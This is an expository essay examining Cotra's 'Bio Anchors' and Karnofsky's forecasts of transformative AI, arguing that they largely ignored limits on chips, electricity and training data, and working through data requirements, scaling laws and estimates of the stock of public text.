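# Data, electricity and chip supply as limits on the compute-based AI forecasts of 2020–2021

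## What the 2020–2021 forecasts calculated and what they assumed about supply

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts of its arrival often start from computing power, which can be measured and priced and has grown along with AI's capabilities. The approach goes back to the 1990s, when Ray Kurzweil and others estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and when a machine that powerful would cost a few thousand dollars. Most of their dates fell between 2010 and 2030.

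Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought those dates too early. She argued in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that even if a machine is powerful enough to run something like a human mind, somebody still has to find the right program, and the search could cost far more than the machine. Cotra (2020) tried to estimate that cost in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report usually known as Bio Anchors. The report influenced many people who work on AI safety, and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, presented its numbers to a wider public in 2021. Both Cotra and Karnofsky assumed that money could buy computing at a falling price. They said much less about whether the chips, electricity and training data would exist in the quantities their forecasts implied.

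AI developers call the search for the program training. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict a very large body of text one token at a time. A token is on average about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read.

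Bio Anchors estimates a probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. It then forecasts how many FLOP a developer can afford in each later year. The probability that such a model can be trained by a given year is roughly the share of the distribution at or below that year's affordable FLOP.

### The computing that training would need

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked to biology for a standard of comparison. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, since the things people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For her main scenarios she then used this formula:

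Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. Cotra's central value for F is 10¹⁶. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. The last term is the number of stretches of length H that training requires, and it rises with the number of parameters, P. Cotra used the proportions of existing networks to estimate P at about 3×10¹⁴, a little below the number of synapses in a human brain. Her central value for the exponent α, 0.8, comes from measurements on language models.

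In one of Cotra's examples, a developer wants a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, and judging each attempt takes an hour of play. The model has 3 billion parameters and performs 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700, the last term comes to about 65 billion attempts of an hour each. The whole product is about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at the price Cotra assumed for 2020. If one second of play were enough to judge an attempt, the cost would fall by a factor of 3,600, to around $56,000.

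Horizon length was therefore Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years plausible. The argument for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Natural selection produced that ability in animals by acting over whole lifetimes, so a developer might also need months or years of a model's experience to see which of two versions learns better. However, people can often judge a step before its final consequences are known, and a long piece of reasoning may break down into short steps that a model can learn separately. A model may also learn most of what it needs by predicting the next word. Because the choice was hard, Cotra split her neural-network scenario into three, and she added three other biological comparisons, which she called anchors.

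| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, raised about a thousandfold | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, one second to 17 minutes per trial | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes, trials of a year or more | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, 17 minutes to 12 days per trial | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
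| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, 12 days to 32 years per trial | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

These are Cotra's own figures. A 2022 illustrated summary by the research group Epoch AI gives slightly different ones, with 15% on the short horizon and 20% on the long.

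The lifetime and evolution anchors count operations directly instead of using the formula. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand because machines had so far needed far more experience than people to learn the same task. She also ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those up to 10²⁷, because a company would already have trained a transformative model if so little compute were enough. These last two adjustments moved the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. For evolution, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ FLOP a second, her guess at the combined computation of about 10²¹ ancestors with nervous systems like a roundworm's.

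The weights are judgements. Cotra told Filan that nearly all the criticism she had received was about the weights, and that using equal weights gave a fairly similar median.

### The computing a developer could afford

The other half of the model calculates effective compute from price, spending and algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year of 2020. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP counts as 10³¹ FLOP of effective compute.

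Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and level off by 2100 after a millionfold fall. The millionfold figure is a guess based on past prices, which had fallen by twelve orders of magnitude in about 75 years. She allowed half as many, six more, for the rest of the century.

She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. She reasoned that by 2040 a company with the prospect of building a transformative model could raise hundreds of billions of dollars from its cash and by borrowing against its market value, and might spend about $100 billion of that on computing for the final training run. Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion over that period requires spending to double roughly every two years, although she used two and a half years in the interview with Filan. She capped this growth at 1% of the largest country's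 GDP, based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. After reaching the cap, spending rises with GDP at about 3% a year.

For algorithmic progress, Cotra started from OpenAI's finding that the computing needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years, because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at a transformative model that does not yet exist. (In December 2022, Epoch AI estimated the halving time at nine months.) She capped the total gain at one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor, and told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" in setting those caps.

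At her 2020 price, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. If that price halved twelve times by 2050, a dollar would buy roughly 4×10²⁰ FLOP, ignoring the gradual flattening of the curve. A budget of $800 billion, about the level at which she expected the ceiling to take hold, would then buy 3×10³² FLOP. With a thousandfold gain in efficiency, this would be equivalent to 3×10³⁵ FLOP in 2020. That is ten times the median for the medium horizon, but several hundred times less than the median for the long horizon.

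In the same calculation, affordable effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year while all the trends continue at full speed, so a shortage that cut the largest possible training run to a tenth would delay the forecast outcome by two or three years. Making up the same loss would take much longer once spending had reached its ceiling and the other trends had begun to slow.

### Results, and Karnofsky's reading of them

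With these inputs, the probability of transformative AI is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) summarized her earlier conclusions as a probability of roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and said they had been close to her overall view.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar with the Forecasting Research Institute, recalculated Cotra's forecast using price and spending inputs from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction. Their median answers implied that computing prices would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years. With Cotra's training requirements unchanged, these inputs lowered the probability of transformative AI to about 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. The most pessimistic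 inputs gave 7% and 31%. However, the superforecasters expected the most expensive run up to the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and by 2023 Epoch AI's estimates already included a more expensive one. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that growth will be slow, but the exercise does show that slower growth in affordable computing, whatever the cause, would remove a large part of the later-century probability.

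In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky summarised the results as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. He acknowledged the premise that "computing power is the bottleneck", and said a project also needs researchers, experiments and, above all, a way to give the AI an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. He wrote that this last requirement might prove prohibitively difficult.

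He also passed on a warning from Cotra's report that the model's probabilities are probably too high for the next few years and too low beyond about fifty years. In the near term, obstacles outside the model, such as regulation, can delay a project that has the money for its computing. Over a longer span, researchers are likely to find routes to transformative AI that do not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. Any argument for lowering the later-century probability has to account for these other routes, which Cotra's model leaves out.

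A second essay by Karnofsky, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, explains what he thought the exercise was good for. He agreed with most of the criticism, including that transformative AI would almost certainly not come from one giant run of blind trial and error, and that computing was probably not the only major obstacle. But on Cotra's projections, developers would be "swimming in compute" by 2060, with enough for nearly any training run one could imagine needing, and they would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and significantly surprised if it had not by 2100. His own probabilities were at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100, though he could sympathise with someone who put the last figure as low as one in three.

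Errors about brains or horizon lengths would weaken this argument less than the original forecast, but limits on supply would weaken it more. If factories and power stations cannot deliver the computing that Cotra projected for 2060, the abundance Karnofsky assumed will come later or fall short of what he had in mind.

### Chips, electricity and data in the model

Bio Anchors accounts for chips only through their price. Cotra started with the hourly rent of an Nvidia V100, then the most advanced AI chip on public sale, running at about a third of its theoretical speed. Bio Anchors calculates the largest affordable training run by multiplying the budget by the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and uses the same number for a budget of $1 million as for 1% of American GDP. In practice, if a buyer increases an order a thousandfold, factories may be unable to fill it, and the buyer then has to wait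 or pay more.

Cotra expected computing to get cheaper mostly because chips would cost less to make and own. Heim (2021), in the four-part series *Transformative AI and Compute*, explains how she reached a possible 144-fold improvement over about twenty years. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3 and chip designs suited to AI a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 comes from three doublings as the industry matures: chipmakers spread research costs over longer product cycles, buyers keep their chips for more years before they become obsolete, and production gains from scale and specialisation. So even if chips stopped improving, computing would keep getting cheaper for a while. This is a reasonable account of costs, but it has little bearing on what buyers pay, or how many chips they get, while demand exceeds output.

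In passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra described her hardware forecasts as the estimates in the document most likely to be "knowably mistaken". She had not read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts or interviewed hardware experts about the question. She trusted the price path to about 2040 but called it "substantially more murky" after that, when physical limits on chips begin to matter more.

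Electricity enters the forecasts even less directly, through the price of compute. Heim explains that the price of renting a chip in the cloud covers the hardware, the energy, perhaps some engineering time and the owner's profit. The price of a FLOP therefore includes the cost of power, which was a modest part of it for AI chips. The calculation does not include whether a utility can supply enough power at one site, or by what date.

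Some contemporaries did consider such limits. Heim judged that spending on training could not keep growing at its recent pace, though he saw room for a large further rise. He cited Ryan Carey's 2018 estimate that the trend could last another three and a half to ten years, and the view of Neil Thompson and colleagues that it was economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser addressed supply more directly in *AI and Compute*, a January 2022 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They asked how much longer training compute could grow as it had, and considered cost, energy and the output of GPUs, the processors most AI developers use.

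Cotra's purpose explains part of the gap. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether transformative AI had a serious chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years, so she concentrated on the early part of the distribution. Filan asked her about another physical limit, the time a training run takes. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP on a machine that performs 10²⁰ FLOP a second would take about 100,000 days. She thought developers could shorten this a good deal by processing many examples in parallel. She was unsure about the largest anchors, and allowed that the problem might stretch the right tail of her forecast, the later dates she had given less attention.

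The formula includes data as a quantity of experience, although a reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* wrote that the original report had left data quantity out. The formula uses this quantity only to calculate how many FLOP the model must perform while it learns. Cotra also counted data as an expense. She guessed that a whole project, including salaries, data, training environments and smaller experiments, would cost two to ten times as much as the computing for the final run. She never compared the amount of experience required with the amount that exists or that developers could produce. Her estimate of the chance that at least one of her anchors would prove sufficient was conditional on access to "the requisite data and environments".

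Cotra and Karnofsky accounted for possible shortages of data and environments by judgement. Cotra told Filan that such a shortage was a reason to expect transformative AI later than the model implied, even once the computing was affordable, and that ways around a single giant training run were a reason to expect it sooner. She widened her distribution somewhat to allow for these factors and gave no separate figure for data. Karnofsky thought that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and environments, and relied on the problem being solved in the decades after 2036.

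## How much training data the forecasts implied

Karnofsky expected developers to find the data in time, but that is hard to assess without knowing how much they would need. Bio Anchors gives no separate figure, but its formula for training FLOP implies one. The formula multiplies F, the FLOP the model performs per subjective second (about 10¹⁶), by H, the length of a trial, and by K × P^α, the number of trials, where P is the number of parameters. With the values of K and α from Cotra's video-game example, a brain-scale model needs about 6.5×10¹⁴ trials, or roughly two per parameter.

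Multiplying H by the number of trials gives the total experience the model must process, in subjective seconds. Multiplying that experience by F gives the training FLOP, so dividing the training FLOP by F gives the experience. For the short-horizon scenario, 10³¹ FLOP divided by 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second is 10¹⁵ subjective seconds, or about 32 million years.

| Scenario | Typical trial | Experience at the median, subjective seconds | In years | Multiple of GPT-3's training data |
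|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 10 thousand |
| Genome | 5 years | 3×10¹⁷ | 10 billion | 3 million |
| Medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 3×10¹⁸ | 100 billion | 30 million |
| Long horizon | 1 year | 10²² | 300 trillion | 100 billion |

The last column uses Cotra's estimate that GPT-3's training data amounts to about 10¹¹ seconds of reading. The table omits the lifetime and evolution anchors because they do not use the formula and do not specify a model size.

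A person reads about three or four words a second, according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. At this rate, the short-horizon median is 4,000 to 5,000 trillion tokens. For the longer horizons, human lives are a better comparison than text. The roughly 100 billion people ever born have lived about 10²⁰ seconds in total, including sleep. The medium-horizon median is about 3% of that total, and the long-horizon median is about a hundred times as large.

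The three horizons require different amounts of experience almost entirely because their trials differ in length, since a brain-scale model needs about the same number of trials in each. In the genome scenario a trial lasts for years, but the model has only about 750 million parameters and needs far fewer trials, so it needs less total experience than the medium-horizon model.

### How firm these numbers are

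All four figures are medians of wide distributions. In the short-horizon scenario, the range of trial lengths alone changes the data requirement by a factor of about thirty in either direction. Cotra obtained her medians by combining whole distributions. Multiplying her central values instead would give about twice as much experience as the table lists for the long horizon, and about twenty times as much for the short.

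The mix of horizons is a larger uncertainty. A transformative model would probably have to learn skills on many timescales at once, and the average length of a trial depends on how well the quick skills carry over to the slow ones. Cotra tried a simple split in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest trials, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to trials of 32 years. The average trial lasts about 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. The data requirement is proportional to this average, so it changes by a factor of about 150,000 between the two cases. Cotra was very unsure which share was closer to the truth.

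Some evidence supported short trials. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota, reached a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty. It won mainly through fast fighting skills, which made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

The estimates also assume the methods of 2020. Better algorithms would reduce the FLOP needed for training, but not necessarily the data. A tenfold saving would cut the data needed to a tenth if it came entirely from learning more from each example, but would not change it if it came entirely from using fewer FLOP per example.

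### Experience that a model generates for itself

Human writing could not supply the larger amounts, and Cotra did not expect it to. Her formula counts everything a model processes during training, including games against copies of itself and its own attempts at a task. DeepMind's AlphaStar had played 400,000 years of a single game, StarCraft, by the end of its training. That is about 10¹³ seconds, or about 1% of the short-horizon median.

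For the long horizon, Cotra imagined many copies of a model competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. The hope was that rivalry between the copies would reward general intelligence, as rivalry between people may have done during human evolution. Alternatively, a model could spend a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person could then judge the result.

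The long-horizon median implies about 3×10¹⁴ trials, each lasting a year. If people had to judge every trial, each person now alive would have about 40,000 results to assess. Cotra therefore thought that human interaction could make up only a tiny proportion of the data. One way to make limited human feedback go further is to train a smaller model to predict people's ratings and use its predictions for most of the trials. This works only if judging results is much easier to learn than doing the task.

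Developers could in principle generate most of the experience by computer, so the quantities in the table do not by themselves show that data would run out. The formula already includes the FLOP a model performs while acquiring that experience. Developers would also need tasks rich enough to teach the relevant skills and a reliable way to score the attempts. Scientific research has no equivalent of the rules and winner that a game like StarCraft provides.

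### The dispute over datasets and environments

In December 2021 a commenter called greghb objected to Bio Anchors on the grounds that data might be a much bigger bottleneck than computing. greghb considered Cotra's brief allowance for missing datasets and environments the weakest part of the analysis. greghb also thought OpenAI had been lucky with GPT-3, because there was already an enormous amount of human-written text to train a model to predict the next word. If that approach stopped working, developers would have no obvious use for more computing. A forecast would then have to estimate what data a transformative model needs, and greghb doubted that anyone knew what such data would look like.

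Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computing for one training run could, for a tenth as much, pay 2,000 trained professionals $100,000 a year each for five years to collect data and build environments. This would only have to work for one transformative task. He added that people need little data to become generally intelligent, so a machine might not need much either.

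The hiring plan would provide 10,000 years of work, while the short-horizon scenario requires 32 million years of experience. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on what those professionals produce. If they only recorded themselves at work, they would supply a tiny fraction of the requirement. They could supply much more by building environments in which a model practises by itself, or reduce the requirement by collecting more informative examples.

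greghb's answer was that the data people know how to buy, such as translated texts or captioned videos, looks typical only because it is the easy kind. Data that contains the structure of a hard task is itself hard to create. Researchers also lacked good tests of general language ability, and without them they could not say whether a dataset held enough information to teach it. Cotra's own examples of work that short-horizon models might automate fit this pattern. For customer service, a developer could start with text from the internet, add transcripts of recorded calls and then use ratings from customers. Each step draws on material that a business already has or can easily collect, which is much less true of original research.

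greghb pointed out that evolution has already shaped the human brain before it starts learning, whereas Bio Anchors assumes a network like GPT-3, which could do far less with a lifetime of experience. In Cotra's estimates, the amount of training data needed depends heavily on this difference. If a brain-scale model could learn with 10²⁸ FLOP, the lifetime anchor's median, it would process only about 10¹² subjective seconds of experience, roughly ten times as much as GPT-3. She gave that anchor a weight of 5%.

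Kokotajlo also thought the forecast already allowed for a shortage. It gave a 10% probability that none of the anchors would be enough, and he took perhaps 5 percentage points of that to cover a severe bottleneck in data or environments. He said anyone who disagreed could raise the figure. But Cotra's 10% assumes that the data and environments are available, so the risk of a shortage is additional to it. Kokotajlo agreed that the model would be better if it treated data explicitly.

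When Karnofsky joined the discussion, he sided with greghb on most of the specific disagreements. He was unconvinced that one task out of many would be enough, because if there were several independent ways to transform the world, transformative events should have been more common in history. He called the objection one of the most compelling to Bio Anchors, and on the whole stronger than those in the critique that had prompted the discussion, which was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk.

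Even so, he kept roughly the same probabilities. If computing became plentiful and data scarce, he expected developers to shift their money and attention to data. They could record researchers and contractors at work, design products that collect useful information, and use AI to find and clean more of it. He thought science and engineering were especially suitable because so much of the work leaves a digital record. He also thought that most of the difficulty of the human environment comes from competing with other people, and that competition between AI systems might reproduce this difficulty without a detailed copy of the natural world.

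Kokotajlo and Karnofsky were right that companies would pay for data. Developers now buy records of experts doing their work and build reinforcement learning environments, as Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* describes. This is better evidence that companies will pay than that they can get enough data, and the doubt about long tasks has persisted. *Data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, a response to the later forecast AI 2027, argues that a lack of data on projects lasting months could delay human-level AI by years or even decades. In Cotra's terms, it argues that the training mix must include long-horizon tasks and that data for them will be the hardest to supply.

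### The cost of running environments

Running an environment also takes computation, which the formula doesn't include. Bio Anchors assumes that nearly all training FLOP go to the model. This is clearly reasonable for text, code, images, audio and video, where the computer only has to feed the model stored data. Some mathematical environments also take very little computation to run and could still be rich enough to train a highly intelligent system.

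Cotra was less sure about simulated worlds containing complex physics or other creatures. She believed that programs playing video games used about as much computing as the games themselves. Since those programs were still far from perfect, she thought developers could train much larger models on the same games, which would reduce the environment's share of the computing. Any other intelligent agents in the world could be copies of the model in training. If the model and environment do use about the same amount of computing, leaving out the environment understates the total by a factor of two, which hardly matters when the anchors differ by many orders of magnitude.

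Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that the assumption fails for the evolution anchor. That anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only the activity of animals' neurons. How a neuron behaves depends on what the animal sees and touches, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' surroundings. Similarly, a program learning Go needs a simulated board as well as a player.

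Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. The game Minecraft needs a machine capable of about 5×10¹¹ FLOP a second, while simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might require far more power than existing supercomputers have. The answer mattered to him because he found the evolution anchor unusually persuasive. He thought that with as much computing as evolution used, one would have a good chance of producing human-level intelligence. If the anchor underestimated that amount, it would be less useful as an upper limit on the computing needed.

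*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) estimates that running the hardware for Minecraft for all of evolutionary history would take about 5×10²⁷ FLOP, and running the hardware for an atmospheric simulation would take about 4×10²⁹. Both are negligible next to the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. But these figures cover only one copy of the game or one model of the atmosphere, and neither includes generating sensory input for the 10²¹ animals that the anchor assumes are alive at any moment.

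A commenter on Sempere's essay made a more useful calculation by starting from the compute budget. The anchor allows 10²⁵ FLOP for each second of evolution, so adding 4×10²⁴ for the environment would not change the order of magnitude. Spread over the Earth's surface, that addition gives every ten-metre square about 10¹² FLOP a second, comparable to a good graphics card. This might be enough for detailed physics at the scale of a large animal, but not for a separate detailed world for each worm, which would raise the total by about seven orders of magnitude. Sempere replied that objects would have to move between squares and that keeping the world consistent would be difficult.

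Other estimates depend heavily on what the simulation includes. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for a simulation down to the level of atoms, and one of 10⁴⁵ that Ege Erdil derived from the energy the Earth receives from the sun. When they replaced Erdil's assumptions about efficiency with the energy use of human brains and bodies, they got 2×10⁴⁰ to 6×10⁴⁰, slightly below the original anchor. Their method does not answer Sempere's question, because simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. They had first tried to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up after about 15 hours. They also noticed that a simplified world would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which was to rely on what evolution actually did instead of guesses about what might have been enough.

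Cotra had left some room for error by not lowering the anchor, even though she thought researchers could improve on natural selection by using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness. She kept it unchanged partly because she might have missed other computation, such as simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons. Another commenter suggested that, in the later decades of the forecast, the compute needed to simulate a world may fall more slowly than the compute needed to train a model. The anchor would then come within reach later than Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress implies.

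Even removing the evolution anchor would lower the 78% probability of transformative AI by 2100 by at most ten percentage points, because the anchor has a weight of only 10%. Sempere recommended that most readers change their views by between 0.1% and 10%, and that people who rely mainly on this anchor change theirs by more.

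## How much human text exists and how fast training uses it

Text is the one kind of training experience that already exists in bulk and that researchers can roughly count. Language models are trained mostly on text, so the amount people have written is likely to be the first data limit a developer meets. How soon that happens depends on how much text larger training runs need, and researchers' estimates of this changed a great deal between 2020 and 2022.

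### Why larger training runs need more text

Researchers measure how badly a model predicts the next token and call the result its loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. Adding parameters reduces only the second term. If a developer keeps enlarging the model without adding text, the second term eventually becomes smaller than the third, and extra computing reduces the loss by less and less.

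A developer with a bigger budget should therefore increase both model size and training text, in a proportion that depends on the measured values of α and β. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had made similar measurements at OpenAI on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that with ten times the computing, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

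Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best ratio of text to parameters in three ways, and each time found that the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so ten times the computing calls for about three times as much of each. This works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. To test the result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against 60% for Gopher.

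There are two explanations for the disagreement with the 2020 law. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that the earlier experiments used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made shorter training look less effective than it was. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and it should fall over the length of the run. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the gap to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues worked mostly with small models and did not count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large part of a small model. Correcting for this roughly reconciled the two laws, while changing the schedules did not.

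Later experiments have confirmed that text and parameters should grow together, though the ratio of 20 is less certain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites evidence that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large runs to compare, and saw signs that their method might overestimate the best size for very large models, in which case large runs would need more text than the rule implies. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow because α and β are almost equal.

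Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a run's training compute is C = 6ND. With 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, which gives C = 6D²/20. Solving for the number of tokens:

D = √(20C/6)

The table applies this to training runs of several sizes, including 2×10²⁹ FLOP. In a 2024 report on whether training could keep growing at its recent pace, Epoch AI thought a run of that size would likely be possible by 2030.

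| Training FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8×10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | Chinchilla |
| 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | About 170 times Chinchilla's computing |
| 2.7×10²⁸ | 15 trillion | 300 trillion | Estimated stock of usable public text |
| 2×10²⁹ | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | Epoch AI's projection for 2030 |
| 10³¹ | 290 trillion | 5,800 trillion | Short-horizon median in Bio Anchors |

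Because of the square root, a hundredfold increase in computing requires ten times as much text. Under the 2020 law the need would grow far more slowly, and a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would take about 10 trillion tokens, less than Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Kaplan and colleagues did not expect their law to hold that far, because at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, it conflicted with their own measurements of the effect of limited data. Still, anyone who relied on it in 2020 had little reason to worry about running out of text.

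Cotra's formula was less optimistic, implying 4,000 to 5,000 trillion tokens for the short-horizon median, close to the 5,800 trillion in the last row. So the Chinchilla result hardly changes the amount of data her brain-sized model needs, but it means developers need far more text than they expected for all the smaller runs along the way.

### Estimating the stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; heavily revised in 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the supply of human text. The revised version starts by estimating the number of pages in Google's index, which Google does not publish. The researchers chose 100 words, measured how common each one is in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if one page in a thousand contains a word and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index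 holds about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was also about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These central values give a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. Combining the full ranges gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. For comparison, Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open datasets, contains about 130 trillion.

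The weakest part of this estimate is the size of Google's index, which by the same method has not grown in ten years, although people keep adding pages. Old pages may be vanishing as fast as new ones appear, or Google may be limiting the size of its index. Google and Common Crawl may also under-represent text from outside the West. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, compared with 20% of the web in another survey. If the survey is right, the total could be a little over twice as large.

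Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise of little use. Filtering experiments had shown that models often do better when developers discard most of the text they collect, and Villalobos and colleagues judged that between 10% and 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed. They then multiplied the supply by three to five, because a model can learn something from reading the same text several times. Their central estimate of the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens (a fifth of 510 trillion, multiplied by three), with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

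By the formula above, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP, and the ends of the interval correspond to 3×10²⁷ and 3×10²⁹ FLOP. Public text would therefore run out near the largest training run that Epoch AI projected for 2030, and well before the short-horizon median, which needs about twenty times the central estimate.

### When training would use it up

To estimate when this would happen, Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of training sets in two ways. The first projection extends the past trend. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, the number of training tokens grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest sets in 2024 held roughly 10 trillion. Four more years of that growth would bring them to about 330 trillion. The second projection uses the Chinchilla rule to convert a forecast of training compute into tokens.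 It stays close to the first until about 2030 and then grows more slowly, because money, chips and power limit compute.

They gave the two projections equal weight and found a median date of 2028 for using the whole stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. They expected the stock to reach about 400 trillion tokens by then, enough for a training run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP.

In the 2022 version, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2024. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality because they assumed such text was an even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers. They attribute the change to two later findings. The first, that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections, raised the estimate fivefold. The second, that several passes through the same text do little harm, raised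 it by a further factor of two to five.

The estimated stock of text rose about thirtyfold between the two versions, but the date when training would use it up moved by only four years. Training sets that grow by a factor of 2.4 a year grow thirtyfold in just under four years, so even a very large error in the stock estimate changes the date only modestly. The date is much more sensitive to whether training sets keep growing that fast.

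The date when the text runs out also depends on how large a model developers choose to build. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text can be nearly as good and much cheaper to run. Developers therefore often go far beyond 20, a practice known as overtraining. At five times that ratio, a run with the same compute needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and the stock would run out in 2027, at about 6×10²⁷ FLOP. At a hundred times the ratio, it would have run out in 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of ten and the 8-billion-parameter version by nearly a hundred.

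A developer short of text can keep enlarging the model without adding text. In a simple calculation with the Chinchilla formula, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could improve the model as much as up to about two further orders of magnitude of normal scaling. After that, the shortage of text, represented by the formula's third term, prevents nearly all further improvement.

### Training sets disclosed in 2025 and 2026

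Several developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, publish how many tokens they train them on. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table last updated in February 2026, lists many of these figures.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | 2025 | 25 trillion |
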